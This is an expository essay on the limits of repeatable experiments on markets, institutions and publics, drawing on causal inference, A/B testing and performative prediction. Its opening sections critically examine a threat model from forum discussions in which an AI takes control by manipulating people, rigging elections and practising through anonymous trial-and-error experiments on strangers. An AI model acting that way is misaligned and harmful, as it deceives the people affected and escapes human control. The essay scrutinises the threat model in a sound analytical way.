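# The non-repeatability of experiments on live social, financial and political systems

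## What makes an experiment repeatable

An experiment is repeatable when the experimenter can run it again from nearly the same starting point, and so can attribute a different result to whatever they changed between runs. Software testing comes close to this ideal, because a programmer can run a program's tests a thousand times in an afternoon, starting each time from the same files. But if someone keeps sending the same question to a licensing authority, an official opens a file on the sender after a few letters, later letters go to a lawyer, and soon each answer depends as much on the earlier letters as on the question.

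Markets, companies, governments and publics resemble the licensing authority in this respect. A *live trial* is any action on one of them meant at least partly to learn how it responds. A *reset* would return the target to its exact state before the trial, so that another trial could start from the same point. Programmers can reset a program with little effort by restoring a saved copy, but there is no saved copy of a licensing authority.

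### The premise of cheap iteration

Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI depend on the assumption, often unstated, that experiments on people and institutions can be repeated. Physical projects are slow because materials have to arrive, machines break, and chemical reactions take time. An AI that acted only through computer networks would avoid most of these delays. It could send messages, place orders and publish text using almost no time or money. According to these arguments, it could therefore learn to influence people and institutions by rapid trial and error, much as a programmer debugs code.

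Parts of this reasoning appear in two June 2013 discussions on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. In the post *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI"), a writer with a background in materials science doubted that even a superhuman AI could build molecular machines at will, but was convinced that it could take control by ordinary means, such as manipulating people and rigging elections. The writer compared its advantage over human opponents to that of computers over human chess players. In a follow-up thread, *How probable is molecular nanotech*, one participant objected that social skill is risky to practise. Children practise dealing with people for years with little at stake, the participant argued, yet very few become skilled politicians, and an AI without such low-stakes practice might need years to become a "super-negotiator". The reply was that the internet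 offers "plenty of opportunities for anonymous interaction with people, perfect for running safe experiments", and a huge archive of conversations that the AI could search first.

Some skills can be learned through repeated trials on different people. Someone learning to haggle online can try one approach on a stranger, abandon the account if it fails, and try another approach on someone else from a new account. The new account resets only the experimenter's reputation. The first stranger still remembers the first attempt, and the method works because there are plenty of other strangers. A plan that needs approval from one particular authority can't switch to another after a failure, so its prospects depend on how much the experimenter can learn about that authority from trials on others. Statisticians have worked out in some detail how much trials on some targets can reveal about another.

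### Units, control groups and the outcome nobody sees

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out the vocabulary, building on earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin. A *unit* is the thing that receives one version of a treatment: a patient, a household, a plot of land, a country. The effect of a treatment is always relative to some alternative, which Holland calls the control, and the units that get the alternative make up the *control group*. Each unit *u* therefore has two possible outcomes. Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is the outcome if the unit gets the treatment, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is the outcome if it gets the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

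Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u)

Only one of the two outcomes happens. The other is the *counterfactual*, the outcome that would have followed if the unit had received the other version. A textbook chapter, *Problem of causal inference*, describes a patient, Joyce, who would live four more years on the standard treatment but only one after a new surgery. The surgery's effect on Joyce is a loss of three years. Doctors who give her the standard treatment see her live four years and never learn that she would have lived only one after surgery. Holland named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Neither better instruments nor greater intelligence can solve it, because the missing outcome never happens. An experimenter can only estimate that outcome using assumptions.

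In daily life the assumptions are so safe that people forget them. In Holland's example, a person who sees a dark room, flicks the switch and sees the lamp come on feels sure of what happens in that room with the switch off and with it on. That confidence depends on *temporal stability* (the room would respond the same way at another time) and *causal transience* (the earlier period with the switch off does not affect what the lamp does next). If the light had already been flickering on its own, the inference would fail. It also fails for a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course, because the child cannot then take the standard course as someone who has not yet learned the material. Nearly all of the effect of a year of schooling is *carryover*, which is the effect of an earlier treatment that persists into a later test period.

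Another way around the problem is to find two units so alike that one can stand in for the other, then treat only one of them. Laboratory scientists prepare their samples carefully to make this plausible, though Holland notes that looking alike does not prove that two samples are interchangeable.

Because people and institutions differ, experimenters usually estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on a single one. The average effect is the mean of Y<sub>t</sub> minus the mean of Y<sub>c</sub>, and experimenters estimate each mean from a different group. The groups have to be comparable, so experimenters assign units to them at random. Suppose a company tries a new style of application on the authorities it expects to be friendly. Those authorities would have approved 60 percent of its applications anyway, compared with 40 percent elsewhere, and the new style adds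 10 points. The company sees approval rates of 70 and 40 percent and credits the new style with the whole 30-point difference, although 20 points would have been there without it. Random assignment removes this bias, though the groups can still differ by chance. A/B testing, the cheapest form of this method, randomly assigns a website's users to two versions.

The method estimates only an average effect. Holland's education director, who wants one reading program for every first grader in a state, can use that average. But if effects vary a great deal from unit to unit, someone who cares about a single unit may find the average irrelevant, "no matter how carefully we estimate it". This problem arises when someone practises on anonymous strangers to persuade one licensing authority. Ten thousand conversations would give an excellent estimate of how strangers respond on average, but that estimate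 applies to the authority only if we also assume that its officials, acting under statute and on the record, respond much as strangers in a chat do.

### Five conditions for cheap repetition

Holland's assumptions, together with the plain matters of time and money, yield five conditions that make trial and error cheap.

1. There is a reset, or there are many similar units. Either one lets the next attempt start fresh.
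2. There is little *interference*, which is an effect of one unit's treatment on another unit's outcome. Holland's notation takes this for granted, since Y<sub>t</sub>(u) has no place for what happened to anyone except *u*. If one customer's discount annoys a neighbor who paid full price, the neighbor no longer shows what customers do when nobody runs a trial.
3. The response rule stays the same. An action that worked on Monday should work on Friday, for the same reasons.
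4. Feedback is quick and readable. The experimenter soon learns what happened and can tell the effect of the trial from everything else that was going on.
5. Failure is affordable. A bad result leaves the experimenter with the money, access and freedom to try again.

The table shows how they apply to four targets. In the stock market trial, a trader tests a strategy with real orders, and in the central bank trial, an outsider tries to influence an interest rate decision.

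| Condition | Code sandbox | Busy web page | Stock market | Central bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset or many similar units | Full reset | No reset, but many similar visitors | No reset; many stocks, but they move together | Neither |
| Little interference | Yes, copies run separately | Usually | No, one order alters the price for others | No, officials confer and markets react |
| Same response rule | Yes, until someone edits the code | Roughly, for weeks | No, other traders adapt | No, members, data and priorities change |
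| Quick, readable feedback | Seconds; pass or fail | Days; clicks are easy to count | Quick but noisy | A few decisions a year, with many causes |
| Affordable failure | Yes | Usually | If the stake is small | Doubtful, since access and trust are hard to regain |

The web page does well without a reset because each trial can use new visitors. The stock market responds within seconds but does badly on most of the other rows, so fast feedback alone does not make a target easy to experiment on. The premise that iteration is easy is weakest here, because a network connection makes it easier to send an order or a letter but does not bring the next rate decision forward or provide a second central bank to practise on.

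### Trials that leave traces

The best-known argument that social policy fails these conditions is in Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). The paper divides problems into "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves, and "wicked" ones, among which it counts nearly every question of public policy. The fifth of the ten properties it lists for wicked problems is that every attempted solution is a "one-shot operation", because it leaves traces that nobody can undo. A city cannot easily correct a freeway after seeing how it works, because by then it has spent the money and altered many people's lives. An experimental curriculum still affects its pupils when they are adults. Any effort to repair the damage is a new intervention with its own irreversible effects.

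Chess was their example of the opposite case, since a lost game seldom matters to any other game. *For FAI* compares outplaying institutions with outplaying people at chess. A chess program can lose any number of practice games, and the board goes back to the same position after each one. Its record shows what machines can do when losses do no lasting harm and resets are perfect, which is weak evidence about a contest in which the opponent remembers the earlier games.

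Rittel and Webber also doubted that planners could interpret their results. Suppose a city hires more police. Arrests go up, and offenses go up too, slightly more slowly than the economy grows. Supporters of the policy can say that crime would have risen even faster without the new officers, that an unusual influx of criminals spoiled the comparison, or that it is too early to tell. The first defense is a counterfactual, and with one city and no control group, there is nothing to check it against.

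Governments do learn from trials. They pilot a benefit in one region before extending it, copy what worked for a neighbor, and amend laws that turned out badly. Rittel and Webber's claim that there is "no opportunity to learn by trial and error" is too strong, as their own curriculum example shows. The pupils who sat through a failed course cannot have the year back, but the school system gets a new intake every autumn and can teach the next class differently. If it assigns classes to courses at random, it can learn a great deal, as Holland's education director does. How repeatable a trial is therefore depends on whose position one considers, since the same trial can be a one-shot operation for the pupil and a routine one for the state.

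Rittel and Webber partly answered those who would proceed by small steps. They argued that small improvements can entrench the larger problem. For example, an office that computerizes its paperwork saves money but makes its structure harder to change, because the new system was built around that structure. They also held that each wicked problem is essentially unique, so planners who copied San Francisco's subway in a similar-looking city could go wrong because commuting habits differed. Both points are reasons for caution, but neither establishes that small trials teach nothing. The uniqueness argument shows only that a decisive difference *might* exist. How often one does exist is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between, say, subways and tax reminders.

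Some questions are hard to fit inside a repeatable trial. *Scaling up* (2021), a white paper on experiments in the social and behavioral sciences, classifies questions by the size of the population, the length of the study and the complexity of the interactions among the people in it. Laboratory experiments are more flexible than A/B tests but are still severely constrained in these respects, while problems such as political polarization, economic growth and security involve large, diverse populations interacting in complex ways over long periods. An experimenter who wants a trial that is easy to repeat therefore tends to run a small, short and simple one, and then has to guess how its result scales.

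### Three different obstacles

Writers who say that nobody can repeat an experiment on society may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

People who call an experiment unrepeatable may mean that the trial changes the system. A reading course teaches its pupils to read, and a large purchase uses up the shares on offer at the current price. This can happen even if nobody notices the trial or objects to it. Researchers can repeat the experiment on units that haven't been through the trial, if there are any, and sometimes they can simply wait for the change to wear off.

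They may mean that the system reacts against the trial. The licensing authority works out that someone is probing its rules, and tightens them. Fresh units then help only while they don't share information with each other, and every further trial adds to the chance that someone notices. Anonymity helps against this obstacle, which is the one the forum reply about safe experiments addressed, but it helps much less against the other two.

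People who call an experiment unrepeatable may also mean that the moment cannot recur. An election happens once, with particular candidates in a particular economy, and this would be true even if a trial did not change the system and nobody resisted it. An experimenter can partly get around this by running both versions at the same time, so that the conditions of the moment affect both groups alike. The result is a sound estimate for that moment. Using it a year later again requires something like Holland's temporal stability, the assumption that the effect does not depend on when it is measured.

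*Social Psychology As History* (Gergen, 1973) argued that social psychology is closer to history than to physics, for three reasons. Publicizing psychological findings alters the behavior they describe, people resist such findings because they value freedom and individuality, and the dispositions under study shift anyway as the culture changes. A reply, *Comment on Gergen's "Social Psychology as History"*, suggested that Gergen had overstated the effects of publicity and resistance, and that the processes beneath social behavior may be fairly stable even though the material they work on varies endlessly.

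Gergen (1976), in *Social Psychology, Science And History*, answered that social life is so complex that people can find support for almost any supposed regularity after the fact, and that adding ever more qualifications to a theory eventually makes it untestable. This is a more serious problem for a science seeking timeless laws than for someone with a practical aim. People's dislike of being manipulated probably lasts, but the kind of letter that strikes a licensing official as manipulative may change within a few years. An applicant needs to know what strikes officials as manipulative now, and that knowledge has to stay true only until the license comes through. Gergen thought the important question was whether social knowledge inevitably goes out of date. For anyone planning a live trial, how quickly it does so, relative to the time needed to gather and use it, matters more.

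## How A/B testing makes repetition possible, and where it fails

Within days or weeks, large websites can learn how people respond to a change, usually well before the answer goes out of date. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer report in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022) that the bigger companies start more than 100 new experimental treatments every business day. The three had worked on tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies can't return users to the state they were in before a test, so they rely on large numbers of similar visitors and random assignment instead.

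### From assignment to rollback

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether a shorter checkout page would lead more visitors to buy. Before the test starts, the team picks the metric it will use to judge the result, here the share of visitors who buy something (the *conversion rate*). Choosing the metric afterwards would make it too easy to find an apparent success. If the new page changed nothing and the team looked at 20 unrelated metrics, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it would still have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

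The shop's software then randomly assigns each visitor to the old page or the new one, and shows returning visitors the same version. At first only a small share of visitors, perhaps 1 percent, see the new page. Companies call this gradual exposure a *ramp-up*, and *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes it as a standard way for large platforms to manage risk. If the new page crashes on some phones, the shop loses a few sales and switches it off. If nothing breaks, the team raises the share to half, waits for enough visitors, and compares the two conversion rates.

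If the new page does worse, the team rolls it back by restoring the earlier version of the software. Rollback is the closest an online experiment comes to a reset, but it does not reset the visitors' memories. Someone who saw a lower price last week still remembers it. Missault, Masoero and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*, warn that users may need time to learn a new version and may remember earlier treatments, so their behavior today can depend on last week's version as well as today's.

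These memories usually do little harm to the shop's next test, because the software draws new random groups and people who remember the earlier trial end up in both. The comparison stays fair, but its result now applies to a population that has already been through that trial.

### How many users a test needs

Chance differences between two groups shrink slowly as the groups grow, so a small effect takes a great many users to detect. Kohavi and colleagues give a standard rule for the number of users in each version:

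n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the metric, a measure of how much it differs from user to user, and δ is the smallest change the team wants to detect. By convention, a result is *statistically significant* if a difference at least as large as the one observed would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when the two versions are equally good. The *power* of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when the real change is δ, and the rule assumes a power of 80 percent.

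The number 16 follows from these two choices. The standard error, σ√(2/n), is the typical size of a chance difference between the groups. The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The true change must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.8 in total, for the observed difference to have an 80 percent chance of exceeding it. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives about 15.7σ²/δ², which rounds up to 16σ²/δ².

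In the paper's worked example, 3.7 percent of a site's visitors buy something, and the team wants to detect a relative lift of 10 percent, which would bring the rate to 4.07 percent. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so σ² is 0.037 × 0.963, or about 0.0356, and δ is 0.0037. The rule gives 41,642 users per version, or more than 83,000 across both versions. Because δ is squared, detecting a lift half as large would take four times as many users.

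Kohavi and colleagues contrast this with a test that a website for marketers had published as a success. Of 82 visitors who saw the old page, 3 bought something, and of 75 who saw the new one, 12 did, a 337 percent lift in the conversion rate. The difference was statistically significant. But with about 80 users per version, the test had only a 3 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent lift, and at such low power even the direction of a significant result is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The three researchers had never seen a change improve conversions by anywhere near that much.

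A commenter on the paper's public draft objected that if the new page really had more than quadrupled sales, a few dozen visitors would have been enough to show it. Kohavi replied that a team has to choose its sample size before it sees the result, and that lifts above 5 percent are rare. If they are that rare, a huge effect in a tiny test is much more likely to be luck than a real improvement.

By the same rule, a test with few units can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose an applicant could try an old and a new style of application on 200 licensing authorities, 100 for each style, and half of the authorities would approve an application in the old style. Then σ is 0.5, and the smallest effect the applicant could reliably detect is 4σ/√n, or 20 percentage points. Raising the approval rate from 50 to 60 percent would be well worthwhile, but the test would miss an improvement of that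 size about 70 percent of the time.

### Most tested ideas fail

Companies would need fewer tests if their staff could predict which changes would work. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of how often tested ideas really improve their target metric. For each estimate, they calculated the *false-positive risk*, the probability that a statistically significant improvement is not real.

| Source of the estimate | Ideas that succeed | False-positive risk at 80% power | False-positive risk at 20% power |
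|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

To see where the 22 percent comes from, take 100 ideas of which 10 really work. Tests with 80 percent power will detect 8 of those 10. Each of the 90 useless ideas has a 2.5 percent chance of looking like a significant improvement (the other half of the 5 percent consists of apparent losses), which adds 2.25 false successes on average. So 2.25 of the 10.25 apparent successes, or 22 percent, are false. In general, if π is the share of ideas that do not work, α is the chance that a useless idea looks like a success, and 1 − β is the power, then

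false-positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π))

The success rates are rough, because they come from sources published between 2006 and 2022 and companies count successes differently. A low rate may also partly reflect how good the products already were, since a team that has made the obvious improvements is left with the doubtful ones. Even so, the teams were specialists with detailed records of how huge numbers of people had used their products, and at most of the companies in the table more than four of every five ideas failed. Their data and experience helped them decide what to try, but they still needed repeated trials to find the few ideas that worked.

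They also depend on repetition to check their successes. Kohavi mentions in another comment on the draft that Airbnb's search team set its significance threshold at 1 percent instead of 5, and reran tests with p-values between 1 and 10 percent. In the example of the 100 ideas, suppose the company retests all its apparent successes independently. About 6.4 real successes and 0.06 false ones would pass again, and the false-positive risk would drop below 1 percent. An experimenter who can try each idea only once has a false-positive risk of 22 percent, or 53 percent if the test has a power of only 20 percent.

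Repetition can also mislead a team that keeps testing variants of an idea until one succeeds, because each test is another chance to get a false positive. Kohavi and colleagues list this among the practices that raise the false-positive risk above the figures in the table. The same problem arises in a quick series of trials on anonymous strangers if the experimenter remembers the approach that worked and forgets how many failed before it.

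### When one user's treatment reaches another

All these calculations assume that the version one group gets doesn't affect the other group. That is nearly true of a checkout page, but in a marketplace the two groups may be competing for the same customers.

An experiment on the accommodation site Airbnb in March 2019 measured how much a test's result is biased when guests can switch between the groups being compared. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team raised the guest fee on some listings and lowered it on others. If the site assigns fees listing by listing, a guest sees both kinds side by side and may choose a lower-fee listing because it is cheaper. The higher-fee group loses that booking and the lower-fee group gains it, so the test exaggerates how much a higher fee reduces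 bookings. If Airbnb raised the fee on every listing, guests would have no lower-fee listings on the site to switch to.

To measure the distortion, the researchers randomized over two experimental designs. They sorted about 2.6 million listings into clusters of up to 1,000, using records of which listings guests had viewed in the same search session. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they assigned fees listing by listing. In the rest, they gave every listing in a cluster the same treatment. The listing-by-listing design put the loss from the higher fee at 0.345 bookings per listing, and the cluster design put it at 0.277. (To protect Airbnb's data, the paper multiplies all outcomes by an undisclosed constant, so only the ratio between these numbers means anything.)

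The gap is 19.76 percent of the listing-by-listing estimate, plus or minus about 9 percentage points. The team's 2020 preprint reported 32.6 percent. The published figure is a lower bound on the bias, because some competing listings inevitably ended up in different clusters. It also comes from one kind of change on one site, and Holtz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ordinary marketplace tests overstated effects by up to 100 percent. The bias seemed larger where guests were scarce relative to rooms (29 percent, against 12 percent elsewhere), which would make sense if guests there had more alternatives, but the difference was not statistically significant.

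Restoring the original fees could not return the bookings that some hosts had lost during the test. To offset any harm to hosts, Airbnb ran a week-long "reversal experiment" the following month, in which the two groups of listings swapped treatments. Airbnb could compensate hosts this way because it set the fees for both groups.

Users can affect one another without competing. Recommendation systems learn from users' clicks, and two versions under test often learn from the same pool of clicks. Li and colleagues describe a field experiment in which one version recommended more recently published content. Users of the other, unchanged version also began to consume more recent content, because their version was learning from the first group's clicks. The experimenters assigned whole countries to one version or the other, so friends influencing each other is unlikely to explain much of the result.

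Li and colleagues prove that shared data can make the worse version look better, which matters even to a company that doesn't care whether the measured difference is 20 or 25 percent. In their model, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value, and has to balance exploring unfamiliar options against exploiting the ones that have done best so far. An algorithm that explores too little does badly on its own, since a few unlucky results may lead it to settle permanently on a poor option. During the test, it can perform better than the other algorithm because it learns from the other's exploration without having to try as many poor options itself. If the company then gives it to everyone, that exploration stops and performance falls.

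The test still ranks the two algorithms correctly when the worse one is worse because it explores too much. Li and colleagues suggest using the ramp-up to tell the cases apart. If overall performance gets worse as more traffic goes to the apparent winner, the company should distrust the comparison.

### Randomizing whole clusters

*Cluster randomization*, the remedy in the Airbnb experiment, groups units that are likely to affect one another and gives every unit in a group the same version. This reduces bias but leaves far fewer independent units. The nearly two million listings in the Airbnb experiment formed only 5,960 clusters. An earlier Airbnb pricing experiment tested a milder change and had too little power to detect interference, even though it covered millions of listings. *Experimental Design with Host Networks* (2026), a draft from Airbnb, examines the same trade-off between bias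 and power when the experimenter randomizes entire networks of hosts who work together.

Some populations are also hard to divide into clusters. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn measures the effect of a change for viewers on the creators whose posts they see. Each cluster is one creator and a set of viewers. But viewers see posts from many creators, and under an earlier method about 30 percent of interactions crossed between treatment groups.

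Dropping every creator for whom more than 20 percent of interactions crossed over would have removed about 85 percent of them, leaving 339,000 out of 2.2 million. The overall share of interactions that crossed over would have fallen only from 30.03 to 28.73 percent, because the dropped creators' viewers still interacted with creators in both groups. A newer method removes the creators with the worst crossover a few at a time and reassigns their viewers to the remaining creators, which brings the share below 10 percent. Some bias remains, and because the remaining creators are not typical, LinkedIn has to reweight the results to estimate the effect on everyone.

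### Switching a whole market back and forth

Sometimes a company cannot divide its users between versions. Missault and colleagues point out that charging users different prices for the same item could amount to price discrimination, which brings legal and ethical problems. A *switchback* experiment avoids this by giving everyone in a market the same version for a while, then choosing a version at random again for the next period.

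*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) gives the example of a ride-hailing company that compares a fare of $2 per mile with one of $2.20. The company divides 20,000 ride requests into 20 blocks of 1,000 and in effect tosses a coin to choose the fare for each block. It then has 20,000 observations but only 20 independent assignments.

In *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, a paper from the delivery company DoorDash, Pankratev (2026) works out how much precision is lost when versions are assigned to whole districts. Some of the variation in outcomes is specific to each order and averages out as orders accumulate. The rest comes from shocks that affect a whole district at once, such as a rainstorm, and extra orders from the same district in the same hour do not average those out. Districts of unequal size reduce precision further, because the result then depends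 heavily on which version the largest districts happened to get.

In Pankratev's example, each district averages 20 orders per hour, and shared shocks account for 20 percent of the variation. The standard deviation of the number of orders is 1.5 times its mean. For an ordinary A/B test, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/20, or 0.05. The switchback adds 0.20 × (1 + 1.5²), or 0.65, for a total of 0.70. The switchback therefore needs 14 times as much data to reach the same power. The extra data is needed to avoid the bias that interference between users would cause in an ordinary test of such a market.

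The drawback is that one period can affect the next. If a higher fare draws drivers into the city center, they are still there when the lower fare begins. Experimenters usually ignore the first part of each period, which works if the carryover is short and they know roughly how long it lasts.

Liu and Zhong calculate what happens when carryover lasts longer than the blocks. Their design has 300 blocks of 1,000 requests each, and the analyst allows for a fare's influence on the next 5,000 requests, so the only usable data come from runs of six blocks that all happened to get the same fare. The 300 blocks form 50 such runs, and each has a 1 in 32 chance of being uniform, so on average fewer than two are usable. The test needs at least five usable runs to reach significance at the 5 percent level. Even with 300,000 requests, there is a 98 percent chance of getting fewer than five.

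Longer blocks would help, but they prolong the experiment. Suppose a new pay rule affects whether people buy a car to drive for the company, and they take three months to decide. Each block must then last more than three months, and five blocks take well over a year, during which fuel prices, competitors and local rules may all change.

The theory behind newer designs also depends on the effects of past conditions fading quickly. Jia, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference*, allow the connections between units to change during a test, as they do when drivers move around a city, but assume that the influence of earlier conditions decays exponentially. For an outcome measured on a scale from 0 to 1, they show that ignoring conditions more than *r* periods old leaves a bias of at most e<sup>−r/t</sup>, where *t* is larger when that influence decays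 more slowly. With a cutoff of one week, this limit is below 0.001 if *t* is one day, but 0.79 if *t* is 30 days, which rules out almost nothing. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) also covers carryover of limited length and leaves unlimited carryover to future work.

Holtz and colleagues say Airbnb is a poor candidate for switchbacks because guests often visit the site several times over days or weeks before they book. A guest who first saw a room under one fee may book it under another. Switchbacks would be even harder to use with institutions that take months to revise a policy, or people who take years to change a habit.

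### Short tests and lasting effects

A two-week test can accurately measure a change's effect during those weeks but still mislead about the following year. One reason is the *novelty effect*, a response to a change's newness that fades as people get used to it. Suppose a redesigned button raises clicks by 8 percent in its first week, and the effect then halves every week. A two-week test would show an average lift of about 6 percent, but by the eighth week almost nothing would remain. Conversely, regular users may be slower with a new layout at first, so a short test can reject a design they would have come to prefer.

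Experimenters can look for these patterns by plotting the effect day by day, or by separately examining new users, who never used the old version. They can also run the test for longer, but then they can't repeat it as quickly. If each attempt builds on the last, a company that needs six months to judge each change can make only two attempts a year.

The metric may be a poor guide to what the company wants in the long run. A shopping app that doubles its notifications may get more visits this week but lose customers over the next year as they tire of the messages and delete the app. Teams rely on weekly visits because they can count them by the end of the week, while the loss of customers takes months to show up and has many other causes.

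There is some evidence that effects often change direction over time. *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (Pankratev, 2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues, who used experiments on a ride-hailing platform to estimate 890 curves showing how a treatment's cumulative effect changes with its duration. Sixty-eight percent of the curves changed sign. Some of those reversals may be noise around effects close to zero, and ride-hailing is unusually prone to carryover, but a figure that high suggests that a short test can often get even the direction of an effect wrong.

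Greater precision does not help with this problem and can make it worse. Pankratev simulated switchbacks with carryover strong enough to reverse the sign of the measured effect. A simple analysis reported a significant effect in the wrong direction 11 percent of the time. The most precise method, which uses machine learning to remove predictable variation, did so 38 percent of the time, because it reduced the noise without removing the bias.

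### What the platform can do because it owns the system

Platforms come close to meeting the five conditions for easy repetition, largely because they own the system they are testing. An outsider, such as a seller, an advertiser or someone with a set of anonymous accounts, may reach the same users but lacks most of these advantages.

A platform has many similar units and decides which of them get which version. A seller can change a price or reword a message but normally cannot make the site show each version to a random half of its visitors. Some platforms offer split-testing tools that let advertisers run proper experiments, but the platform sets the terms and can withdraw access.

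Ownership also helps a platform limit interference. Airbnb built its clusters from records of what guests had viewed, and LinkedIn from records of who had interacted with whom. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) compared six designs on samples from public datasets, with simulated interference added. The best choice was ordinary randomization by user for one dataset, switchbacks for another and clusters for a third. The paper's method for choosing a design relies on replaying each one on historical logs, which an outsider seldom has.

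The platform only partly controls the response rule. Its engineers can hold the rest of the software fixed during a test, but they cannot stop users from learning or competitors from reacting. For an outsider, the platform itself also keeps changing. If the company starts 100 new treatments a day, a seller whose sales rise after a new product description may be seeing the effect of an unannounced change in the search ranking.

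A platform gets quick, readable feedback because its servers record every visit and purchase, including visits by people who saw a listing and ignored it. A seller sees its own orders and whatever summary the site provides. Someone who sends messages to strangers usually sees only the replies, and cannot tell whether the people who didn't reply disliked the message or never opened it.

Finally, a platform can limit the harm from a bad version by testing it on 1 percent of its users first and switching it off as soon as the metrics drop. An outsider can also start small, by sending ten messages before a thousand, but it cannot take back messages that people have already read. If the platform closes the outsider's account in response, only the platform can reopen it.

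## Systems that change in response to predictions and rules

A/B testing works best when people respond to a page next week much as they did this week. They are less likely to respond the same way when they are reacting to a prediction about themselves or to a rule used to judge them. Social scientists have argued about this problem for almost a century, beginning with economic forecasts.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity that alters the outcome (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*). For example, if a respected institute predicts a wheat shortage, farmers may plant more wheat and prevent it. Weather forecasts do not have this problem because they do not affect the weather. Researchers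 now call the influence of a prediction or model on the outcome it predicts *performativity*. It can also make a prediction come true, as when a warning that a bank will fail causes the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money.

### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, replied that a forecaster can in principle allow for the forecast's own effects. Suppose an app publishes a forecast each morning of how full a car park will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and drivers read it before deciding whether to come. Let ŷ be the forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows when the app publishes it. The forecast comes true if

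ŷ = R(ŷ)

The three economists showed that at least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Because outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the difference R(ŷ) − ŷ is at least zero when ŷ is 0 and at most zero when ŷ is 1. Since the difference cannot jump either, it must equal zero for some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct.

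The proof does not provide a method for finding that forecast. The obvious method is trial and error, with the app publishing each morning what happened the day before. The table shows the results of this method for two groups of drivers. With the mild reaction, R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.5ŷ. With the strong reaction, R(ŷ) = 1.25 − 1.5ŷ, except that the outcome cannot go below 0 or above 1.

| Day | Forecast (mild) | Outcome (mild) | Forecast (strong) | Outcome (strong) |
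|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.725 | 0.163 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.163 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.525 | 0 | 1 |

With the mild reaction, each error is half the size of the one before, and the forecasts settle near 0.533. With the strong reaction, the app starts only 0.1 away from the correct forecast of 0.5, but each correction overshoots by more than the last. From day 5 on, the forecasts swing between 0 and 1.

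An app that made smaller corrections could still succeed. If it moved its forecast only halfway towards the previous day's outcome, its forecasts for the same drivers would run 0.6, 0.475, 0.506, 0.498. But if the drivers reacted more than twice as strongly, even halfway corrections would overshoot by more each day, so choosing a safe step requires an estimate of how strongly drivers react. R must also stay the same. If a second car park opens on day 4, the first three days' results no longer show how drivers react to the forecast.

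Some critics doubted that R is continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel, who concluded in 1995 that the 1954 result rarely applies to real societies. Suppose every driver comes if the car park is forecast to be less than half full and stays away otherwise. Any forecast below 0.5 then fills the car park and any other forecast leaves it empty, so no forecast is correct.

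Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that forecasters can handle such jumps by choosing at random among several forecasts. The app could toss a coin each morning to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.5. The car park would be full on about half the days, so the forecasts would be almost exactly right on average, though badly wrong every day. Perdomo proved that, however abruptly people react, forecasters can always find random forecasts that are *calibrated*, meaning that they match outcomes on average. The guaranteed error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as many observations.

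Perdomo's result applies when a prediction affects only the outcome, such as whether a patient develops heart disease, and not the information used to make the prediction, such as the patient's age. Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. For example, depositors might believe whatever a famous analyst says about a bank, so that the bank fails with exactly the probability the analyst announces. An announcement of 50 percent would be perfectly calibrated but give no indication of whether the bank will fail. An announcement of 0 percent would be just as well calibrated, and the bank would survive. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can pass every test of calibration while making the largest prediction errors of any available forecasting rule.

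### Policies and targets

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a related argument about government policy, now known as the *Lucas critique*. Economists often used statistical relationships estimated from past data to predict what a new policy would do. Lucas objected that these relationships depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a change of policy can change the relationships too.

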